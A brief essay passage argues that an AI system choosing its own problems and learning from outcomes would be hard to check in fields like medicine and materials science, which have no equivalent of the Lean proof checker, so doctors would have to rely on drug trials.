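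We can learn even less from the results about a system that chose its own problems, gathered its own data and learned mostly from the outcomes of its actions. Its work might also be harder to check in fields such as medicine and materials science, which have nothing comparable to Lean. A doctor who couldn't follow an AI's reason for recommending a drug would have to rely on trials, which can show that the drug works in the patients who took it without showing when it will fail in others.
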